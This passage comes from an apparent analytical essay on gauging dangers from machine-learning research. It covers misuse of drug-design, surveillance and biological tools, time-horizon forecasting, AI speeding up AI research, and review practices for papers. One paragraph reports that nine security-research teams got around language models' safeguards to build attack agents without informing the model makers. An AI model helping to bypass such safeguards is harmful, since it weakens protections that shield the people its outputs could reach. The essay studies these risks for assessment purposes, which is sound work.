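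This showed that people who understood a narrow tool could turn it to a harmful purpose quickly and cheaply. The software didn't need to understand war or have its own goals. But its output was a list of predictions. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some value, but this doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could make them.

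von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the danger was almost entirely theoretical. He agreed that such tools were open to misuse and said that everyone in the field already knew it. But no model could reliably tell whether a molecule was practical to make, and many promising drugs fail when people test them. He also saw little reason for anyone to want a new nerve agent when the existing ones are lethal enough. He accepted that a few kinds of new weapon would interest an attacker, but said that current models didn't help to find them.

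He is probably right about where the difficulty lay. Similar tools had existed for years without leading to any weapon that he knew of, which suggests that a lack of ideas for toxic molecules was not the obstacle. But his reassurance applies to the tools of 2022, and someone would have to check it again for later ones.

### Questions to ask about a narrow tool

The disagreement over this case suggests a short test for any narrow tool:

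1. Who could use its output to cause severe harm?
2. What else would they need?
3. Does the tool remove the hardest step?

The last question matters most because a harmful plan usually fails if any one step fails. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of completing the first step of a two-step plan and a 1% chance of completing the second. If the chances are independent, the plan has a 0.9% chance of success. A tool that makes the first step certain raises this only to 1%, while a tool that raises the second step's chance to 10% raises it to 9%.

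For the drug company's software, the answers are fairly reassuring. Only someone with chemical expertise could do much with the list, and they would still have to make a substance and find a way to use it, neither of which the software did. The answers could change if other tools made those steps easier, even if the software stayed the same.

### Computer vision and surveillance

The test's result is much less reassuring for computer vision, the branch of machine learning that interprets pictures and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) investigated how often this research contributes to technology for watching people. They collected more than 19,000 papers presented at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents citing them. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and a Nature Asia press summary (2025) gives the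 same main results as the preprint.

A team of six read 100 papers from the 2010s, each paired with a patent that cited it. They put each document in one category based on the most specific kind of human data its technology extracted.

| Type of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes and roads | 18% | 16% |
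| Other personal information | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things other than people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, which are the study's most quoted figures.

For the full collection, the team had a program search the patents for a list of words that indicated surveillance, and counted any patent with at least one of them as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold. Most of this growth came from the total number of papers cited by patents, which rose about 3.5 times, and the rest came from the larger share.

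The coding was broad. The category for places included a paper about dividing a scene into objects, illustrated with a picture of an office. The team also counted pedestrian detection for self-driving cars. Luca Soldaini, one of the study's authors, defended this choice in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, saying that such cars record people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. This is a good reason to restrict what companies do with the recordings, but a weaker reason to call pedestrian detection surveillance research.

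The sample has limits too. The team read only papers that a patent had cited, so the 90% doesn't describe computer vision as a whole. Only one person coded each document in half of the sample. In the larger analysis, a patent might cite a paper just as background, and a word on the list might appear in a patent that had little to do with surveillance. (The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped the unreliable ones.)

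Counting only bodies and body parts still gives 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents. Counting only body parts gives 35% and 27%. Some errors could make these figures too low. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but tiny print in a figure shows that its categories include "person sitting". The method of matching papers to patents also missed about a fifth of the citations. The study is good evidence that much of the patented research is about people, but not that 90% of computer vision is surveillance.

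Many police forces already have the cameras and reference photographs they would need to use a working face-recognition system immediately. Without such software, people have to watch the recordings, and few governments could pay enough people to watch everyone. The software removes this step, which was probably the hardest one.

The harm still depends on who is watching and why. A shop can use a person-tracker to count its customers, while a repressive government can use it to find everyone who went to a protest. Unlike the drug company, that government would be using the tool for its intended purpose. Kalluri and colleagues did not measure how often people have suffered from such uses, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone built the product. But these harms don't require a system more general than the classifiers of the 2010s.

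### Biological design models

Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe biological tools as narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data. Some predict the properties of a protein or virus, and others propose new proteins or molecules. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an October 2025 update, says that AI systems can design proteins that bind to human targets far more effectively than natural ones. This ability is useful for making medicines, but the update warns that it could also help someone make a weapon. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy.

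Outside reviewers have become more worried about these tools but are still unsure how much the tools add to the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the tools of that time posed no immediate risk, and that many studies were speculative or had weak methods. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open, so about 14% of the best tools were both. These percentages may be based on a small number of tools, since 8 out of 13 would give 61.5%. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress as steady and incremental in its spring 2026 review.

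Few developers of these tools report any precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Epoch used language models to sort about 34,000 candidate papers and extract the details, then checked every reported safeguard by hand. Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Among the frontier language models in the collection, 95% had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Many of the others may not need safeguards because their tasks are harmless. The lack of safeguards is more worrying for the minority that people could easily misuse.

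A few developers have kept some data on viruses and other pathogens out of training. The Arc Institute did this for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, and the developers of ESM3, a protein model, did it for their public version. Epoch warns that anyone who has a model's weights can undo this kind of safeguard by training the model further. Only 3.8% of the models are available solely through an online interface that lets the developer control who uses them. Epoch found public weights for 23% of its models, whereas Bengio and colleagues say that most biological tools have public weights. The two sources presumably counted different sets of tools.

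The size of these models is a poor guide to their danger. The largest training runs for biology used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier runs, and Epoch thinks that a shortage of good data limits progress more than a shortage of compute does. A small university group can therefore work close to the state of the art.

The answers to the test's questions depend on the user. For a novice, the hardest step is probably laboratory work, which a design tool doesn't do, and the trial with 153 novices gave no sign that chatbots had removed that obstacle by mid-2025. A skilled group with a laboratory may find it harder to design something harmful than to make it. A tool would remove their hardest step if it produced a more harmful design than they could have found themselves. The tools are therefore most dangerous when used by people who need the least other help, and there are far fewer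 such people than novices.

General-purpose models could make this group larger. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now operate biological tools and laboratory equipment and take instructions in ordinary language. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, discusses the risks of this combination. An assessor who cleared a tool because only specialists could run it should therefore reassess it once agents can. The capability team that built the agent has a similar problem, since testing the agent alone would not show what it could do with the tool.

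### Whether this concerns machine learning as a whole

Someone who thinks ordinary research is far from danger could accept all of these cases and reply that they call for rules on particular uses. International law already bans chemical weapons, however people design them. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition but did not restrict research on it. On this view, the danger of toxic molecules or police abuse is no reason to examine a paper on translation.

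Hendrycks and Mazeika offer some support for this in a formula they take from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. To make a chemical plant safer, its owner could use less dangerous chemicals, build it far from where people live, or give workers protective clothing. Similarly, a government can control dangerous materials or prepare treatments without interfering with the research that produced a design tool.

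The reply is right about machine learning as a whole. A toxic molecule from a drug company's server shows that one kind of tool needs checking, but it is no evidence about translation or Atari games. The questions are also of little use for assessing general methods such as the attention formula, which is part of many tools but has no output of its own that an attacker could use.

Rules on use are less convincing as a complete answer for the tools themselves, because they depend on somebody being able to see the use and being willing to stop it. A person who has downloaded a model can run it in private, and the harm may be done by the time the authorities notice. With surveillance, the government that makes the rules may itself misuse the technology.

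Critics of the research sometimes go too far. Kalluri and colleagues conclude that changing a few applications is not enough and that people should challenge the foundations of computer vision. Their figures don't justify this, because the same categories include both mass surveillance and software that stops a car from hitting someone. Von Csefalvay feared that alarm about AI-designed weapons would lead to regulation that slowed science without stopping determined attackers. Even Ekins, who wants oversight of computer research that could help design toxins, asks whether people would use restrictions on AI to attack science more widely.

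More specific measures avoid part of this problem. Two proposals for biological tools, for example, would not affect someone who studies image compression. NTI proposes managed access, in which developers give each tool a risk level and check that people who want the riskier ones have a legitimate purpose. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) argue that people have studied the risks of these tools far more than practical remedies, and they pick out seven remedies to develop first.

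Most applied researchers could answer the three questions in a few minutes. A team whose network finds disease in medical scans would struggle to name anyone who could use its output to cause severe harm. Teams that work on toxins, pathogens or tracking people should ask someone outside the project to check their answers. Urbina and Ekins knew their software and its chemistry very well, but they had never considered how it could be misused until a conference invited them to.

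## Estimating how fast the remaining distance could be covered

When to start preparing depends on how far systems are from the chosen danger threshold and how fast they are improving. The simplest estimate assumes that they will keep improving at their recent rate.

### The basic calculation

METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled human working time that a model completes at a stated success rate, has grown roughly exponentially. People therefore describe its growth by a doubling time, D. If the best present horizon is H₀ and the target is H₁, the time left is

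T = D × log₂(H₁ / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come.

In spring 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose an assessor wants to know when a model will reach a horizon of one working month, which is about 167 hours. That is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings.

The length of each doubling is harder to estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose figures near the middle of this range in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In April, Kokotajlo estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

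A more recent starting point is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Its reported horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours, which is 2.1 doublings short of a working month.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours in March 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 6 months (March 2027) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months (May 2027) | 8 months (May 2027) |
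| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 13 months (October 2027) |

A four-month doubling time gives May 2027 from both starting points, so progress between March and September was close to that rate. This check is rough because the 16-hour figure was a minimum and METR changed its tasks in between.

The estimated date is later if the system must be more reliable. Mythos Preview's horizon at an 80% success rate was about 4 hours, according to Naam. Reaching a working month from there would take 5.4 doublings, or until about the end of 2027 if each doubling takes four months.

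Errors in the measured horizons affect the estimated wait much less than the choice of trend period does. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. By comparison, the 2019 trend gives a wait more than twice as long as the 2024 trend does.

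### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the doubling time will stay the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks its measurements, reports that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about when one will come.

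It also assumes that the tasks measure the same thing at every length. METR's January update lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because the set of tasks changed. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, only 5 had times from people who had done them, and the rest had estimated times. Fithian's finding that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard is another reason for caution.

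Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but very different horizons in other work, such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. A capability with a tenth of the software horizon would be 3.3 doublings behind, so at four months per doubling it would reach the same horizon about 13 months later.

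Even within software, a working month on METR's tasks differs from a month of an experienced employee's work. The people METR timed were skilled but did not know the projects, much like new contractors. The tasks also have clear instructions, and a program can score the results.

Naam thinks these differences are large enough to make the forecasts useless for real research. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes on Google's. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

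How fast the time horizon is growing depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that these tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours and that a curve of the kind METR uses passes through both points for each month. The 50% horizon then rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months.

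If these trends continued, agents would reach tasks that take a working month in just over two and a half years at a 50% success rate and in about 14 years at 80%. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and the tasks may have become harder. But the agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. On METR's own tasks, in contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

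Which trend matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can try again may need only occasional success, but trying again helps only with tasks where results vary between attempts. Among METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Testing the method on the past

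GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes according to METR's January measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would double 5.1 times in three years and reach about two hours by March 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours.

The prediction was too low by a factor of at least eight. Uncertainty about GPT-4's horizon can't explain much of the error. If that horizon had been 6.9 minutes, the top of METR's range, the prediction would have been about four hours. The horizon had to double about every 4.4 months to get from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years.

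This test is slightly unfair because nobody had measured the trend in 2023. METR had measured it by March 2025 and suspected that progress had sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of nearly an hour. Extrapolating 13 months from there would have given about 3.5 hours with the seven-month doubling time and about 9 hours with a four-month one, both too low.

A METR employee had the same experience in 2026. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, the employee writes that January forecasts of the year's progress in software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later. The best measured horizon in January was about five hours, and the long-term trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about twice that.

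These forecasts were all too low, but their errors are not independent, because they cover the same few years of unusually fast growth. The errors show that using the longest available trend was a mistake in this period, but not that the next forecast will also be too low. A forecaster who now uses the fastest recent rate could easily predict too much growth.

### Capabilities that seem to arrive suddenly

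In Go, recent progress was a poor guide to future progress. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Go programs had been improving steadily, but DeepMind combined their search methods with deep neural networks and used far more hardware. Extrapolating from the older programs would have missed the effect of deep neural networks, which they didn't use.

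Some recent benchmarks held up for about as long as Coulom's forecast did. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. In between, Epoch corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. Some models may therefore have deserved higher scores in 2025, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

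ARC-AGI-3 lasted an even shorter time. It gives a model unfamiliar interactive puzzles without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the best frontier model scored 0.5% at launch in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that September with ARC Prize's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, but that figure is not comparable with the earlier scores.

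Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect sudden changes in the models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no three-digit additions right until about 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply.

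Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way of scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model must get every digit of an answer right to earn a point. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting all n right is

P = pⁿ

If a model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others, raising that chance from 50% to 90% raises its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right from 3% to 59%. Giving credit for each digit would show steady improvement. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option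 highest.

This explains many sudden jumps in scores well, but it is less reassuring about danger, because breaking into a network also requires an attacker to complete every step. In a 32-step attack like the one in AISI's simulated company network, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack 3% of the time. At 95% it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. These figures exaggerate the effect, since a real agent can recover from some mistakes. But the all-or-nothing score is what matters to the victim, even if the underlying ability improved smoothly.

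Later work suggests that the scoring method is not the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring method gave partial credit.

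Assessors may be able to get some warning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained smaller models directly on a task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have. In the best cases, this let them predict the ability in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Developers have often increased training compute by more than that between generations, so an assessor would have little time to prepare. Measuring the steps of a dangerous task separately, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, could also help by revealing partial progress, as giving credit for each digit does.

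### AI that does AI research

If AI systems help develop their successors, the doubling time could shrink. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, described a more ordinary process than the one people had mostly imagined, in which a single program rewrites its own code. AI research consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks and running experiments, and developers can automate them one at a time. The resulting tools then help people make better ones. No system needs the goal of improving itself, and people can continue to direct the work.

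Developers' accounts in 2026 resemble Drexler's. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Researchers value the agents highly, but these figures don't measure how much faster the models improve.

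METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development work. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single capability index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Infobae notes that METR considered this share very uncertain.

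Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the two figures could both be roughly right. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

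If AI makes the work it helps with 12 times as fast, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires it to help with about 52% of the work. Even if AI did that share instantly, the whole would be only about 2.1 times as fast, because the other parts, such as waiting for a long training run, would still take as long as before. Further acceleration would then depend mainly on extending AI's help to more of the work.

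There are several reasons to doubt the figure of 1.9. METR itself warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding casts doubt on the 80%, though it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff and small experiments.

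As late as September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace, but estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly. Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put it at 1.5 times or more, and a later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate was higher still, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who look only at public models may therefore notice an acceleration several months late.

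An experiment from July 2026 suggests which parts of research remain hard to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and better models have come out since, but the result fits METR's finding in November that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is easy to use where a program can check the answer, but much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

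Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

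Even a modest change in the doubling time adds up. Six doublings at four months each take 24 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, they take about 19, and if each takes 10% more, about 31. The formula for the first case is

T = D × (1 − 0.9⁶) / 0.1

As the number of doublings grows, this total approaches 40 months, so the model predicts an infinite horizon by then. That is impossible, so something must slow progress first. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would do so within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

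Forecasts therefore depend heavily on how people expect the doubling time to change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) listed disagreement about this as one of the main weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons. They were also unsure what horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace human programmers.

### Forecasts and their records

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes largely automated in 2027. The group later moved its forecasts back. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a system that a leading developer would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose, was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028.

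METR's report on Anthropic led to a larger revision. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace its AI systems with the best human researchers in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50%.

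They used several methods to predict the date. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gave the second half of 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The methods agree fairly closely, but most rely on recent data from Anthropic, and an error in those data would affect all of those.

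Their record is another reason for caution. They took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They thought the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why. METR's estimate may instead be too high, in which case the August forecast may have been better than the November one.

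Other forecasters expect general AI much later. AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The website Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts and combines them into a single estimate.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
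| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI outdoes a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

These dates are for different events, so the gap between them exaggerates the disagreement. A system could automate AI research before it could do every office job. The Institute's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. But much of the disagreement is real, since the AI Futures Project expects research automation to lead to the other events fairly quickly. In November, its forecasters put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

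The broader groups have expected progress to come too slowly. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But this record mostly covers benchmarks and short-term milestones. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047, and forecasters could underestimate test scores and still be right that the last parts of a job are hard to automate.

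Zvi takes a view between these extremes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the recent moves towards earlier dates are in the right direction and that many of them correct a failure to respond to earlier evidence, though he worries that some people are now overreacting. He also argues that a plan shouldn't depend on either date, because a small change in the rate of acceleration can make a large difference to the result. That seems right given how often forecasts have moved. A reasonable chance of an early date matters more than the median when deciding when to prepare.

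### Comparing the time to danger with the lead time

Russell argued that people must start on a defence against the asteroid early enough to finish before it hits. Lead time is how long it takes to prepare a working precaution. If the lead time is longer than the time left before systems reach the threshold, the precaution will come too late.

Suppose, for example, that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 167 hours, that the best model now has a horizon of 40 hours, and that the necessary precaution takes 12 months to prepare. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold in about eight months, so the precaution will be four months late even if work starts immediately. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the precaution will be six months late, and if it doubles every 196 days, the precaution will be ready about a month early.

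An assessor can also calculate the horizon at which the work should start. If L is the lead time,

starting horizon = H₁ / 2^(L/D)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times during the year of preparation. Work should therefore have started when the horizon was one-eighth of 167 hours, or about 21 hours.

That still assumes people know immediately what the best model can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how long it can take to find out. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later. A four-month delay allows another doubling, so the starting horizon in the example falls to about 10 hours.

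Work on laws has to start much earlier still. If a law takes three years to write, pass and put into effect, the horizon doubles nine times in the meantime. Work should therefore have started when models had a horizon of about 20 minutes, some time between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Hanson's argument for waiting had some force then, because few people could have said exactly what the law should require.

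Lead times can also change. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, and the agents that speed up other research may speed up some of that work too. More staff could shorten the time needed to build a test or a filter, but would do less to speed up a precaution that needs approval from a legislature or agreement between competitors. Developers can increase the time available by pausing, as OpenAI did in 2026.

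The comparison applies directly to capability teams at frontier developers, since their models are moving along the trend and the teams know about new results months before anyone else. For a general method, the delay between publication and wide use may provide extra time. More than five years passed between the Transformer paper and ChatGPT, but nobody in 2017 knew what to prepare for, and developers with larger budgets and AI assistants could probably adopt a similar method faster now.

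The trend in time horizons does not apply to single-task classifiers, but it does affect applied researchers who build on general-purpose models, because their tools can change without their doing any new research. If a hospital team replaces the model behind its scan-reading tool once a year, and horizons double every four months, each new model will have about eight times the horizon of the last. A safety check made when the team first built the tool could then be out of date after the first replacement.

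## Choosing how much attention the research should get

Special attention is any scrutiny or restriction beyond normal scientific practice, from a paragraph about risks at the end of a paper to a criminal ban. A slight suspicion of danger can justify a precaution that takes little effort, but a more burdensome one needs better evidence, both that the research is dangerous and that the precaution would help.

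### Statements and ethics review

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. The rule covered everyone who submitted a paper, and it cost them little, since authors who saw no consequences could write that. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. The organisers reported rejecting four papers on ethical grounds that year, out of more than 9,000 submissions. In 2021 they replaced the separate statement with a checklist. (Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk sheet asks for more, because authors must argue against their own work.)

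Some of the best evidence on whether such writing changes what researchers do comes from computer security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, updated 2026) examined 54 papers that each introduced an AI agent for breaking into computer systems. Companies can use these agents to test their own defences, but anyone who has one can use it to attack someone else's network. Of these papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged that people might misuse the agent, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or telling defenders how to stop an attacker that uses a language model. Only 7 of the 31 papers that acknowledged the danger reported a countermeasure.

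The researchers were much more careful about their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described a sandbox, a human approval step or some other protection for the experiment. Nine teams got around a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. At least 21 teams published their code.

These figures cover only what the papers reported, and some researchers may have withheld code for safety without saying so. The share of papers with a countermeasure rises to 70% if general security advice and every unexplained decision not to publish code are counted. The field is also unusual because people who build tools for attacking computers can hardly overlook misuse as someone working on translation might. Even so, 43% of the papers did not mention it.

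Six security conferences have ethics rules for 2026 and may reject papers that break them. Most of the 54 papers predate the rules, so the study can't show whether they work. Happe and Cito are sceptical, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without doing anything about them. Only USENIX Security requires every author to list either mitigations or the remaining risks. Happe and Cito also cite an earlier study of NeurIPS impact statements, which they take as evidence that a norm alone doesn't make people deal with harm.

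A compulsory question can still make people think about misuse for the first time, as the conference invitation did for the drug-design team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. This is probably the best reason to ask everyone, but it justifies only a short form.

### What a screen of every paper would find

A conference or a funder might want to pick out the papers that could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Such papers are so rare that even an accurate screen would mostly flag harmless ones.

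Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted about 242,000 AI publications in 2023. Suppose that 36 of them matter, which is the number of innovations on Barnett's list, and that a screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If b is the share of papers that matter, s the share of those that the screen catches, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged papers that matter is

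s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

The screen would flag 32 of the 36 important papers and about 12,100 others. Only about one in 370 flagged papers would be important.

The figure of 36 important papers a year is a rough stand-in. It could be too high, because Barnett's innovations came from many years of research, or too low, because he looked only at pretraining and at two groups of models. If there were 360 important papers a year, 2.6% of the flagged papers would matter, and if there were four, 0.03% would. The assumed 95% accuracy is optimistic. Reviewers filling in the risk sheet would have given nearly the same answers for ConvS2S as for the Transformer, and nobody has shown that they can tell such papers apart that reliably.

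Whether this is a problem depends on what happens to a flagged paper. If a specialist spends an hour on each, the reviews take about seven people a year, which is very little for a field of this size. But if each flagged paper has to wait six months, the screen delays about 370 harmless papers for every important one.

A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 29 important papers and 600 harmless ones, so about one in 22 of the remaining papers would be important. But two reviewers who read the same text will often be wrong about the same papers. The second check should therefore use new evidence, such as an experiment at several model sizes.

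Screening fewer papers would also help. If asking what is new in each paper narrowed the 242,000 papers to 20,000 on general methods, and all 36 important ones were still among them, about 3% of the flagged papers would be important. That rate could justify asking for another experiment, but it would hardly justify stopping publication.

### Holding back a result

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November.

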